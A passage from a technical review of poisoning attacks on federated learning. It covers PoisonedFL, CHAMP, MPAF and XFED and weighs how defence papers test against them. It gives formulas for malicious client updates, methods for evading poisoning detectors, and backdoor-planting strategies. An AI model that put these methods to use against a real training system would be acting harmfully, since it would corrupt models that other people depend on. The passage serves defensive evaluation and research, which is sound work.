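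An attacker could exploit the formula further, because each prediction starts from whatever the client sent last. Suppose the model barely moves and the normal error is 0.1. A malicious client begins with an honest 1.0 and sends 0.1 less in every round. After 20 rounds it sends −1.0, the opposite of the honest value, and its score has never been above 0.1. To detect this, a server would also need to compare the client with the others in the same round.

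Some attacks defeat FLDetector even though they weren't designed to evade it. Xie and colleagues tested FLDetector, apparently using the median to aggregate the remaining updates, since the error rates with and without FLDetector were identical when there was no attack. Under the Min-Sum attack on MNIST, the error rate was 6% with the median alone and 99.7% with FLDetector added. The most likely explanation is that the server removed the honest clients. Min-Sum starts from the mean of many honest updates, which is much less noisy than any single update and therefore easier to predict, so the malicious clients probably had the lower scores.

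FLDetector also depends on regular participation, so Khan and colleagues consider it incompatible with cross-device learning.

### One direction for the whole of training

Attackers can plan across rounds without this restriction, because they can agree on the plan beforehand. In PoisonedFL, an attack that Xie and colleagues propose, the attacker picks a random sign, +1 or −1, for each weight in the model before training starts. All malicious clients then push each weight in its assigned direction until training ends. A network that moves far enough in a random direction stops working, so the attacker does not need to know which direction is harmful.

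Xie and colleagues designed their attack after measuring how often older attacks reverse direction between rounds. In a test on MNIST with a trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues' attack changed the sign of only about 10% of coordinates from one round to the next for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error rate was high. Later the share rose above 40%, and the model recovered. A tester who stopped after 1,000 rounds would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who ran the test to the end.

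In PoisonedFL, each malicious client sends the change in weights

c · ‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖ · u ⊙ s

where s is the fixed vector of signs and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The vector u has length 1 and sets the relative size of each coordinate. To make it resemble the honest updates, the attacker takes the last change in the global model, subtracts an estimate of its own contribution, and keeps the absolute values.

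The factor c sets the attack's strength and starts at 8. The attacker counts how many of the model's weights have moved in their assigned direction over the last 50 rounds. If the server had filtered out every malicious update, about half would match by chance. When the count is not significantly above half, at the 1% level, the attacker multiplies c by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.5.

This test is very sensitive in a large model. With a million weights, about 501,200 matches (50.12%) are enough. The attacker therefore reduces the attack strength c only when almost nothing is getting through, and never raises it again. A better-tuned search might do more damage.

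The experiments used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, with a tenth of them taking part in each round. The PoisonedFL attacker had no data, saw no honest updates and did not know the aggregation rule. In most of the seven older attacks in the comparison, the attacker had access to every honest update. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Rule | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, best older attack | MNIST, PoisonedFL | Purchase, no attack | Purchase, best older attack | Purchase, PoisonedFL |
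|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 2 | 7 | 75 | 11 | 17 | 74 |
| Trimmed mean | 2 | 11 | 89 | 8 | 70 | 54 |
| FLTrust | 3 | 13 | 89 | 21 | 65 | 67 |
| FLAME | 3 | 4 | 89 | 12 | 22 | 28 |
| FLDetector | 5 | 100 | 90 | 17 | 100 | 99 |

FLTrust held up well in the outside tests described earlier but did worse in the MNIST tests. Its formula keeps the aggregate from pointing against the server's own update, but it doesn't stop the model from drifting perpendicular to that update, and a random direction in a large model is nearly perpendicular to any given update. On Purchase, the advantage over older attacks was much smaller, and Fang and colleagues' attack did more damage to the trimmed mean.

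On CIFAR-10, fake clients equal to 5% of the number of genuine clients were enough to break every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. Varying the share of clients in each round from 1% to 100% had almost no effect, although sampling had weakened the attacks of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. All fake clients follow the same signs, so it does not matter which ones the server picks or whether it picks the same one twice. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that cross-silo systems are harder to attack in this way, because a bank or hospital usually has to prove its identity before joining.

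#### Defences built for PoisonedFL

Xie and colleagues tried to detect fake clients that never change the signs of their updates by counting each client's sign changes between rounds. This worked until the attacker adapted. Fake clients that flipped a random 8% of their signs in each round, with tiny values in those coordinates, escaped detection and still ruined the model. A second detector looked for clients whose updates were too alike, but the attacker defeated it by adding random noise slightly larger in magnitude than the malicious update. A third defence scaled down the model's total change at the end of training, but the error rate remained high because the direction of that change was still wrong.

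The second detector computes the distances between clients in each round and then averages those distances, so the noise keeps them large. A server could make better use of history by averaging each client's updates first and then comparing the averages. If the malicious update has length 1 and the noise has length 1.2, the squared distance between two fake clients is 2.88 in a single round. Averaging their updates over 20 rounds reduces it to about 0.14 and preserves the direction they share. Client momentum relies on the same principle, but Xie and colleagues did not test it. This approach would still require clients to take part often enough to build up an average.

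### Adjusting to feedback

PoisonedFL checks how the weights have moved. An attacker who wants a backdoor can check something more specific, whether the new global model has started to learn it. *Stealth by Conformity* builds an attack called CHAMP on this signal. In every round, the malicious client does the following:

1. It trains six small reference models on its own data, three with different amounts of backdoor data and three without any.
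2. It trains a simple classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their outputs on images with the trigger.
3. It applies the classifier to the new global model. The share of trigger images for which the model looks poisoned is the signal vₜ, between 0 and 1.
4. It trains its next update with the loss L_attack + αₜ · L_stealth, where αₜ is 1 minus the average signal over the last few rounds.

L_stealth measures the distance from the previous global model. If the server seems to have rejected recent updates, αₜ rises towards 1 and the client stays closer to that model. If the server seems to have accepted them, αₜ falls and the client prioritises the backdoor. The attacker therefore doesn't need to search for a fixed weight, as the 2018 method required. But αₜ can never exceed 1, so a very small stealth term may still have too little influence.

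The paper reports that attack success against nine defences was, on average, 47.07 percentage points higher than with ordinary data poisoning, but the individual results vary widely. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 trigger images on which the backdoor worked. Robust learning rate (RLR) is a defence that reduces the influence of updates on which clients disagree.

| Rule | Data poisoning | CHAMP |
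|---|---|---|
| Krum | 3 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 1 | 83 |
| Bulyan | 1 | 82 |
| RLR | 26 | 97 |
| Median | 18 | 29 |
| Trimmed mean | 23 | 37 |
| FoolsGold | 47 | 48 |

CHAMP's large gains are mostly against rules that accept or reject whole updates. The next model clearly reflects those decisions, while the median and trimmed mean combine clients' updates coordinate by coordinate, which gives the attacker a weaker signal. On Fashion-MNIST, CHAMP did slightly worse than data poisoning against four of the nine defences.

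The set-up also favoured the attacker. There were ten clients with similar data, and the malicious one took part in every round. The paper describes an attacker who does not know the rule, yet the distance measure was chosen from three options separately for each defence. With the Huber loss throughout, which the paper recommends when the rule is unknown, the average gain on CIFAR-10 would have been about 38 points instead of 43.

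The experiments also don't show how much of the gain comes from the feedback. The data-poisoning baseline has no stealth term, and no attacker in the experiments keeps α fixed. Krum might have accepted updates made with a well-chosen fixed α just as often.

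## Fifty defence papers and six flaws in their experiments

Set-up choices, such as those that favoured CHAMP, also affect how good a defence looks. In *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023) examined these choices in 50 defence papers and repeated some experiments with different ones. Their workshop paper covered datasets, the division of data among clients, training algorithms and attacks. In the longer 2025 version, *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan and colleagues added the type of federation and how papers report accuracy.

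### What the survey counted

Neither version explains how Khan and colleagues chose the 50 papers. The list goes back to 2016, although the workshop paper says the papers come from the past five years. It also includes at least one paper that proposes an attack and several preprints, although the longer version calls the papers "top-tier". The longer version reuses the same 50, so its counts include no papers published after 2023.

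Both versions include a table that classifies every paper. In the longer version, counts from the table do not always match the percentages in the text.

| Choice | Share given in the text | Papers in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only on MNIST | 30% | 7 |
| Gives all clients similar data | about 50% | 23, of which 3 also use heterogeneous data |
| Uses a slow training algorithm | about 40% | 21 |
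| Includes a cross-device test | 24% | 12 |
| Uses only simple attacks | about 40% | 14 |
| Reports accuracy per client | 4% | 1 |

The MNIST figure seems to have changed meaning between versions. The workshop paper says 30% of papers draw most of their conclusions from MNIST, while the longer version says 30% use only MNIST. Thirty-five of the 50 use MNIST in some way. The 14 papers with simple attacks tried only attacks such as random noise, flipped labels and flipped signs. Six more also tried a backdoor but nothing else, and including them would give the reported 40%.

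The table has no column for adaptive attacks. Its row for FLTrust lists three older attacks but leaves out the one that Cao and colleagues built against their own defence. We therefore cannot tell from the survey how many of the 50 defences faced an attack tailored to them.

Khan and colleagues re-ran three defences: the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack. These tests show how much a flaw can matter, but not how many of the 50 papers would have different conclusions without it.

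### An easy dataset

In the first re-test, the server used a trimmed mean and 20% of clients ran Fang and colleagues' attack on that rule. The workshop paper reports that accuracy fell from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST, from 82% to 65% on FEMNIST and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10. A researcher who tested only on MNIST would have concluded that the trimmed mean works.

The survey's summaries of this experiment are slightly inaccurate. Both versions put the loss on MNIST at less than 1%, but it is two points in the figures. The longer version describes the losses as "peaking at 50% for CIFAR10", but 50% is probably the remaining accuracy, which would make the loss 32 points.

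HIDRA and PoisonedFL both ruined models trained on MNIST, so Khan and colleagues overstate its resistance when they call it "intrinsically robust". Their claim also conflicts with the results of an independent benchmark. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two training algorithms and two divisions of the data, for 2,040 combinations in all. Eight of the attacks manipulated updates directly, and seven of those lowered accuracy more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Averaged over all defences and settings, Min-Max lowered accuracy from 95% to 60% on MNIST and from 71% to 66% on CIFAR-10.

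MNIST models started with higher accuracy and so had more to lose, but most of the difference comes from how the benchmark divided the data. Min-Max lowered the accuracy of MNIST models by only 7 to 10 points when all clients had similar data, but by 56 to 66 points when the data was heterogeneous. MNIST is easy to defend mainly when the clients resemble each other, so the first two flaws in the survey are hard to separate. Khan and colleagues' own comparison also mixes them, because FEMNIST clients naturally differ from each other.

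### Clients that are too much alike

Heterogeneous data make honest updates more spread out, so a malicious update can lie farther from the honest mean without standing out. In the running example, two very low malicious values bring the trimmed mean down to 0.95, compared with an honest mean of 1.0. If the eight honest values had ten times the spread, running from −1 to 3 around the same mean, the same attack would bring the trimmed mean down to 0.5. At 25 times the spread, from −4 to 6, the trimmed mean would be −0.25, and the server would step in the wrong direction. A value of −0.5 is an obvious outlier among the original eight values but not in either of the wider sets.

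Khan and colleagues measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST, again with the trimmed mean, under two common ways of dividing a dataset among clients. The first, from Fang and colleagues, sorts clients into one group per class and gives each group extra examples of its class, so clients within a group have similar data. The second draws each client's mix of classes at random from a Dirichlet distribution, so every client's data is different. The table gives the accuracy they report, in percent, and the resulting attack impact, in points.

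| Division of the data | No attack | Fang and colleagues' attack | Attack impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, weakly heterogeneous | 89 | 84 | 5 |
| Groups, strongly heterogeneous | 84 | 75 | 9 |
| Dirichlet, weakly heterogeneous | 88 | 80 | 8 |
| Dirichlet, strongly heterogeneous | 86 | 59 | 27 |

"Strongly heterogeneous data" in a paper could therefore correspond to an impact of 9 points or 27. The two scales of heterogeneity have no common unit, so the rows do not match exactly. The Dirichlet method also gives clients very different amounts of data, while the grouping method gives each client about the same amount. A client with few images sends a noisy update, and the trimmed mean counts it as much as any other, so some of the 27 points may come from this imbalance. Khan and colleagues consider the Dirichlet division more realistic because real clients also differ in size.

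Both methods mainly vary which classes each client has. Ergisi and colleagues point out that clients in FEMNIST differ in handwriting instead. When Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector with slightly noisy images or labels, it caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST. They attribute the difference to honest updates being farther apart in FEMNIST.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark strongly supports this part of the survey. With one gradient per client and round, median aggregation averaged 92% accuracy on MNIST across the eight attacks when clients had similar data, and 52% when they did not. Divide-and-Conquer fell from 95% to 66%. FLTrust held up best, falling from 95% to 88%, but the benchmark gave FLTrust's server clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data.

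### Slow training makes a defence look worse

About 40% of the papers used FedSGD, in which each client computes one gradient per round. In federated averaging (FedAvg), each client trains for longer and sends the total change in its weights, so the model needs far fewer rounds. Khan and colleagues reached higher accuracy with FedAvg than with FedSGD, in 5% to 20% as many rounds.

Training with FedAvg can take far fewer rounds than training with FedSGD, which gives the attacker less time. In the paper that introduced FedRecover, training on MNIST with FedSGD ran for 2,000 rounds, and Fang and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues needed only 50 rounds with FedAvg, and the same attack lowered accuracy by two points. Both experiments tested the trimmed mean on the same dataset against the same attack, yet it appears to fail in the first and work in the second.

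The comparison somewhat favours FedAvg, because Khan and colleagues tuned its settings but ran FedSGD to match the accuracy in earlier papers. Fewer rounds may not be the only cause, since *FedReview* linked the failure of Min-Max in its tests to longer local training.

Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in most of their tests of untargeted attacks. On heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, models under Fang and colleagues' attack averaged 29% accuracy with FedSGD and 55% with several local training steps per round. But backdoors were often more successful with the extra steps. On MNIST with similar clients, the success rate of a simple backdoor rose from 50% to 63%. For Neurotoxin, which hides a backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change, it rose from 15% to 75%. Faster training may therefore help a defence against untargeted attacks and hurt it against backdoors.

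Slow training makes a robust rule look weaker than it is, but it can make a repair method look more useful, because there is more damage to repair. In FedRecover, for example, the server stores every client's updates during training. Once a detector has identified the malicious clients, the server trains a new model without them. It collects fresh updates from the honest clients only in some rounds and estimates the rest from the stored updates.

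On MNIST with FedSGD, Khan and colleagues found that FedRecover raised the poisoned model's accuracy from 80% to 91%, close to the 92% that honest clients alone reach. It fell short of the honest clients' accuracy by 11 points on FEMNIST and 19 points on CIFAR-10. When the detector missed half of the malicious clients on FEMNIST and wrongly removed half of the honest ones, the repaired model reached 59%, two points more than the poisoned one.

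More damagingly, FedRecover did worse on FEMNIST than ordinary retraining with the same number of fresh updates. FedRecover reached about 76% with fresh updates in a fifth of the rounds, while retraining with 40 rounds' worth, the same number, reached almost 80%. With a fast algorithm, the server could discard the poisoned model and start again. Khan and colleagues could not get the original code, so they wrote their own version, which matched the published results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They had no such check for FEMNIST, so imperfect tuning could explain part of the shortfall there.

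### Federations of an unusual size

Only 12 of the 50 papers include a cross-device test. FLDetector and FedRecover rely on each client's past updates, and in a cross-device setting they would have few to use. In an example from Khan and colleagues, ten of 1,000 clients take part in each of 1,000 rounds, so the server receives about ten updates from each client, one every hundred rounds, which is too few to predict the next. A test in which every client takes part in every round would not reveal this problem. It may also exaggerate the danger of an attack, since in a very large federation even the plain average can withstand an attacker who controls only a small share of the clients.

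The usual cross-silo test, with 50 or 100 simulated clients, is not much like a group of hospitals either. Khan and colleagues left real hospital datasets out of their experiments because those datasets have too few clients for 20% to be malicious. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets from four hospitals, six regions and six clinics. With four hospitals and one attacker, there are fewer clients than Krum and Bulyan require, and the trimmed mean becomes identical to the median. Results from 100 clients therefore provide little evidence about which rule such a group should use.

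Khan and colleagues criticise the 50 papers for using only images, though the survey's table lists several text datasets, such as Sentiment140 and Shakespeare. Their own experiments include one language task.

### Simple attacks and strong ones

Khan and colleagues consider the choice of attack one of the most important parts of a test. On strongly heterogeneous Fashion-MNIST, accuracy with the trimmed mean was 59% under Fang and colleagues' attack and 51% under the later attack of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. According to the workshop paper, over 95% of the papers did not use such state-of-the-art attacks.

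Many of these papers could not have tested against the stronger attacks in this comparison. The papers by Blanchard and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues, both among the 14 with only simple attacks, were written before those attacks existed. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also co-wrote the survey, so it measures other people's defences partly by whether they were tested against the pair's own attack. Their own defence, Divide-and-Conquer, is not on the list.

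The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues seems to contradict the survey here. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 50% under random noise and 54% under sign flipping, but was 66% under Min-Max. These are averages over all the defences, though, and a crude attack can ruin a weak defence while barely affecting a strong one. To judge a particular defence, we need the worst result against that defence. Zhang and colleagues also set the strength of *A Little Is Enough* by its usual formula, and report that this made the attack weak on CIFAR-10. Simple attacks belong in a test, but a test that uses only simple attacks is flawed.

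How often the attacker takes part also matters for backdoors. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, found that the trimmed mean and the median could not effectively stop attacks repeated over several rounds. No robust aggregation rule in its tests reliably stopped "dynamic" attacks, in which adversaries optimise the trigger instead of using a fixed one.

### Averages that hide the damage

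Overall accuracy can hide damage to rare classes. Khan and colleagues cut every CIFAR-10 class except class 0 from 5,000 training images to 500. They then trained using the trimmed mean, both with and without Fang and colleagues' attack.

| Measure | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68% | 48% |
| Mean of the ten per-class accuracies | 52% | 27% |
| Accuracy on class 0 | 86% | 64% |

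Under attack, the model kept about 71% of its overall accuracy but only 52% of its mean per-class accuracy. Overall accuracy is high because more than half of the test images belong to class 0. This assumes the test set has the same imbalance as the training set, which fits the figures without an attack almost exactly. On the original balanced dataset, overall accuracy under attack was 43%. The model is worse at nine of the ten classes on the imbalanced data, but the defence would seem to work better there if judged by overall accuracy alone.

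Differences between clients can disappear in the same way. Malkani's heart-disease dataset comes from four hospitals of very different sizes. With no attack, the ordinary median's average accuracy was 72.8%, and its accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 69.8%. When Malkani weighted the median by the number of patients, the average rose to 73.8% but the worst-served hospital fell to 58.8%, because the smallest hospital no longer influenced the model.

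The harm from an attack can be just as uneven. Malkani placed malicious updates one standard deviation from the honest mean in every coordinate, as in *A Little Is Enough*. On the heart data this was the mildest attack on average, but under the median it lowered the worst-served hospital's score by 9.5 points. The smallest hospital has only 16 test patients, so a single patient changes its score by about six points. Malkani repeated the training 20 times, but that does not make the test set larger.

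### When the attacker's own data go missing

A client that turns malicious also stops contributing honest data. No aggregation rule can bring those data back, yet most tests count the loss as damage from the attack. Malkani separated the two by training a third model, the control, in which the client is simply absent:

attacked − clean = (control − clean) + (attacked − control)

The first term on the right is the effect of losing the client's data, and the second is the effect of its malicious updates. When the largest hospital in the heart dataset attacked a server that used the median, the first term was −19.1 points and the second was +0.3. Without the control, the median would seem to have failed badly, although the malicious updates did no measurable harm.

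The first term still depends on the rule. With a plain average, the same hospital's absence caused a drop of only 8.2 points, so more than half of the 19.1 points comes from how the median combines the remaining three hospitals. The second term depends on the attack. Malkani used standard attacks at fixed strengths, none tailored to the rule, so a better attack might have done substantial damage.

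The same loss could affect Khan and colleagues' results for the trimmed mean, which compare training with and without an attack. Losing the honest data of 20 out of 100 clients should matter little if the clients are similar, but it could matter more if they are strongly heterogeneous. Some of the 27 points lost on Fashion-MNIST may be due to missing data rather than a failure of the trimmed mean.

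## How much power a test should give the attacker

Many of the experiments described so far made about 20% of clients malicious, and some also let them read every honest update. Critics say real attackers have far less power, so the tests exaggerate the danger. Others reply that the critics underestimate real attackers. Part of the disagreement comes from two different questions: how badly an aggregation rule can fail, and how badly a particular system is likely to fail.

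### The case for weaker attackers

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) made the best-known case against assuming strong attackers in tests. Two of them had designed the Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks a year earlier, and the other two worked at Google.

Their argument is mostly about cost. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of its clients. The attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break into them, rent a network of hijacked phones, or compromise a popular app, but would then have to evade malware scanners and keep the code working as the app changes. Anyone with that many hijacked phones could use them for bank fraud or ransomware instead. An insider who could control a double-digit percentage of clients would probably control the server too, and then no aggregation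 rule would help.

As of 2022, Shejwalkar and colleagues considered only two kinds of attacker realistic:

| | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clients | up to 0.1% | up to 0.01% |
| Controls | the client's training data | the whole device |
| Sees the global model | no | yes, when the server picks one of its clients |
| Timing | once, before training | in every round it takes part in |

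Both attackers know the aggregation rule. The percentages come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised phones.

The attacks themselves were strong. In model poisoning, the attacker trains the global model to make more errors on honest data, then tries a range of lengths for the resulting update and keeps the most damaging one. In data poisoning, the attacker mislabels examples and adjusts how many it uses to suit the server's rule.

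Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 34,000 clients for FEMNIST, 5,000 for Purchase and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, with 25 or 50 taking part in each round. They tested Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and norm bounding, in which the server shortens any update longer than a fixed length and then averages. Within the realistic limits, no attack lowered accuracy under these rules by more than about one percentage point. Even with 1% of clients malicious, most drops stayed below one point. Sampling explains much of this, because if 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, it receives one malicious update every 200 rounds on average.

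Robust rules can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data and no attack, the plain average and norm bounding both reached 86.6% accuracy, while Bulyan reached 81.1% and Krum 46.9%. An operator who chose Krum to guard against an unlikely attack would lose about 40 points of accuracy even if no attack came.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) renewed the criticism. Of the 14 federated learning platforms it lists, only three offer a robust rule such as Krum. Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested attacks on plain averaging with 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% were malicious and ten were sampled per round. They varied the clients' data, computing power and network connections. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong in idealised tests became less effective or damaged the model's normal accuracy,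 and results varied more between datasets and over time.

Some of their assumptions favour the server, though. They calculate that one client has a 0.001% chance of taking part in five given rounds in a row. But if ten of the 100 clients are malicious, the chance that at least one takes part in each of those rounds is about 13%. They also exclude scaled-up updates because these visibly lower accuracy. That makes sense for a stealthy backdoor, but not for an untargeted attack, which aims to lower accuracy.

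### How the plain average survived

Shejwalkar and colleagues also call plain averaging highly robust in large federations, but their evidence for this claim is weaker. The paper gives two sets of figures for FEMNIST. In the introduction, model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowers accuracy by 10 points and data poisoning by 0.1% lowers it by 2. In the results section, the losses are about 2 and 5 points.

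How they measured accuracy matters more. They reported the best accuracy from any round, but against the plain average their attacker sent an update scaled up by as much as 10²⁰. They acknowledge that one such update stops the model from learning anything further. With three malicious clients among 34,000, the server would pick at least one of them in about 89% of 500-round training runs. The final model in those runs should be useless, so the reported accuracy must come from before the attack. Reporting the best round in effect assumes that the operator notices the collapse and restores an earlier model.

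Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, object that robustness is about the worst case. A plain average fails if the server picks a malicious client near the end of training, however unlikely that is. Norm bounding is safer than relying on chance, because it limits what one update can do and adds almost no overhead.

Whether the remaining losses are small is also debatable. To explain why untargeted attacks matter, Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a company that quietly lowers a competitor's accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82%, and call this a significant loss. Later they call losses of 2 and 5 points very low.

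### The Stack Overflow experiment

Khan and colleagues tested a larger federation of 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. They trained a small language model for 1,500 rounds, with 50 users taking part in each round. Fang and colleagues' attack did serious damage when 20% of users were malicious. Khan and colleagues put this share at 60,000 devices (20% of the full number would be about 68,000) and consider an attack on that scale impractical.

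With fewer malicious clients, the plain average was unaffected, but Khan and colleagues give two different limits for this, below 5% in one sentence and below 2% in the next. They contrast this with Shejwalkar and colleagues, who measured some damage to the plain average even at 0.01%, and conclude that tests need datasets made for federated learning.

The difference in attacks is a more likely explanation. Khan and colleagues used an attack designed for the trimmed mean, which keeps malicious values fairly close to the honest range. If 2% of the values lie four standard deviations from the mean, they shift a plain average by only 0.08 standard deviations. An attacker who knew that the server was averaging would send much larger values. With 2% of clients malicious, the server picks one of them per round on average, so such an update would arrive almost immediately. The experiment shows that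 averaging dilutes a modest shift, but leaves open whether a plain average is safe from an adaptive attacker.

Percentages can also mislead about cost, because an attacker pays for each device. At $25 per phone, and leaving aside the cost of breaking into them, the prices would be:

| Federation | Share | Phones | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's keyboard | 0.01% | 100,000 | $2.5 million |
| Stack Overflow test | 2% | about 6,850 | about $170,000 |
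| FEMNIST simulation | 1% | 340 | $8,500 |
| FEMNIST simulation | 0.01% | 3 | $75 |

The limit of 0.01% may be sensible for a billion phones, but it is far too low for a real federation with 34,000.

### Small federations, fake clients and backdoors

In a group of ten banks, two malicious members make up 20%. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning is unrealistic in such groups because members sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and would risk prosecution. They therefore tested only data poisoning by banks' customers or hospitals' patients, which had a negligible effect even on plain averaging. Their argument is reasonable for outsiders who have to break into several banks, but less convincing for a group of four hospitals, where one dishonest employee or one faulty program could affect a quarter of the updates.

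Attackers may not need to hijack phones at all. Cao and Gong point out that one computer can run many simulated phones with free software. In their attack, MPAF, fake clients have no training data and know nothing except the global model they receive. The attacker picks a useless model θ′, for example one with random weights, and every fake client sends the change

λ · (θ′ − θₜ)

with λ set to a million. Fake clients equal to 1% of the genuine ones reduced a plain average to random guessing. The trimmed mean discards such huge values but still shifts slightly, and the shifts accumulate because the fake clients always pull towards the same model. On Purchase, fake clients equal to 10% of the genuine ones lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 32%. Norm bounding helped only partly. On Fashion-MNIST, the best accuracy under attack was 68%, compared with 85% without an attack. The share of clients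 that the server sampled, from 1% to 100%, made little difference.

MPAF was less effective in later tests. When Mouri and colleagues ran it on MNIST with 20% fake clients, the trimmed mean lost only 5.6 points.

An aggregation rule that treats all clients alike cannot defend against fake clients by itself. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) notes that every client has equal influence, so an attacker with enough fake clients can outvote any number of honest ones. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack in which a single malicious client creates the fake ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the server keeps fake clients out, and say that an operator who cannot do so should fix that before using federated learning. Their low percentages therefore apply only to systems that reliably check whether a client is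 a real device.

Backdoors are a further exception, because the production argument covers only untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can plant a backdoor with simple mislabelled data despite state-of-the-art defences, although such data barely lowers overall accuracy even without a defence. They also cite an attack in which one malicious client made a model trained with plain averaging misclassify a chosen example every time. MIGO, the slow backdoor attack described earlier, could succeed when the attacker controlled 0.1% of clients.

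### Attackers who do not communicate

Most attacks on robust rules require malicious clients to pool their clean updates and agree on what to send. Mouri and colleagues consider this unrealistic for thousands of phones, because their traffic could expose them. In XFED, their alternative, the malware on each infected phone works alone, without information about the aggregation rule or any other client's update.

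Each malicious client first trains honestly and obtains a local model φ. It then looks at how much each weight of the global model changed in past rounds, and computes the median change and the median distance from that median (the "median absolute deviation", or MAD). For each weight, it calculates the median plus four times the MAD. The length of the resulting vector is μ, and the client sends

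φ − μ · φ/‖φ‖

Suppose a model has a single weight, which changed by 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 in the last five rounds. The median is 0.2 and the MAD is 0.1, so μ is 0.6. If honest training gives a weight of 2.2, the client sends 1.6.

The formula suggests why the clients do not need to communicate. Because φ is a whole model and not just a change in weights, the attack pulls every weight towards zero. All clients start each round from the same global model, so their local models are similar and their updates pull in nearly the same direction. This shared starting point coordinates the clients, much as the fixed target θ′ does in MPAF.

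With 20% of clients malicious, this attack lowered accuracy on MNIST by 79 points against FLAME but only by 12 to 15 points against Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. Having 5% of clients malicious was enough to break five newer defences, including FLAME. The attack also worked in a simulation of 50,000 clients with 500 sampled per round. A real phone in such a federation would take part about once every hundred rounds, so it would rarely receive the two successive models needed to compute a change.

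Mouri and colleagues say they disagree with Shejwalkar and colleagues about plain averaging, but the two sets of experiments hardly overlap. XFED removes the need for knowledge and communication, but in its tests 1% to 30% of clients are malicious. In a federation of a million phones, 5% is 50,000 phones. Mouri and colleagues argue that malware could spread that far, and cite earlier Android malware that infected phones unnoticed. Whether it could also alter the training of one particular app on so many phones is still a matter of opinion.

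### Hiding or randomising the rule

Operators could also try to limit what the attacker knows. Zhao, Xie and colleagues studied servers that keep their aggregation rule secret in *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (2024). They accept that malicious clients can identify a fixed rule by trying different attacks and seeing which works best. Their server therefore picks a rule at random each round and keeps the list of possible rules secret.

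The test used 200 clients, of which 20% took part in each round and 2.5% to 10% were malicious. The server chose between Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. Attacks tailored to one of these rules did less damage to the secret mixture than to either a known fixed rule or a random mixture whose list of rules the attacker knew. A version that favoured rules whose results agreed with an update from the server's own clean data did better still, but that extra gain comes from the clean data, not from secrecy.

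A made-up example separates the effect of randomness from that of secrecy. Suppose the attacker has two attacks, which cost the following numbers of accuracy points:

| Attack | Server uses Krum | Server uses the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for Krum | 40 | 0 |
| Designed for the trimmed mean | 10 | 20 |

If the server always uses Krum and the attacker knows it, the loss is 40 points. If it always uses the trimmed mean, the loss is 20. If it instead uses Krum in a random 40% of rounds and the trimmed mean in the rest, and losses average out over rounds, either attack causes a loss of 16 points. Choosing the rule at random reduces the loss, but keeping the percentages secret does not reduce it further, because an attacker who knows them still cannot cause a loss of more than 16.

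The gain also depends on which attacks exist. A third attack that caused a loss of 18 points under either rule would raise the overall loss from 16 points to 18. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the attackers chose from attacks that each targeted a single rule, even when they knew the whole list. None designed an attack for the mixture, so the results may overstate the benefit of randomisation.

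Their theory leaves the same gap. It shows that an attacker who chooses blindly does no more damage on average than one who picks the best attack for the mixture. This follows because an average can't exceed a maximum, and it doesn't measure how much secrecy helps the defence. A second result shows why including weak rules is risky. Suppose that under some attack the aggregate's inner product with the honest mean is −3 for the weak rules and +1 for the sound ones. The server then moves in the right direction on average only if it uses the sound rules more than 75% of the time.

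Randomising is a real defence, though perhaps a small one, because the server draws a rule at random in each round and the attacker cannot know the draw in advance. Keeping the list of rules secret is much weaker protection, because an attacker can guess which well-known rules are on it.

### What each kind of test supports

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can do at least as much damage as one who does not, because the attacker can ignore that knowledge. The same is true of other advantages. For example, an attacker who controls more clients can let some of them behave honestly. The comparison holds only if both attackers have the same goal and face the same server, with the same settings and honest data. It also applies to the best possible attacks, which may be stronger than those a tester has tried.

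A defence that survives a well-designed strong attack is probably safe from weaker attackers with the same goal. Surviving an untargeted attack, however, is no evidence about backdoors, which serve a different goal. The result also holds only while the server keeps the settings used in the test. A trimmed mean that drops 20% of values at each end may pass, but if the operator later lowers this to 1% to gain accuracy, the result no longer applies.

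A defence that fails against a strong attacker is not necessarily unsafe in practice. For example, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack on Krum lost most of its effect on FEMNIST when the attackers could not see the honest updates.

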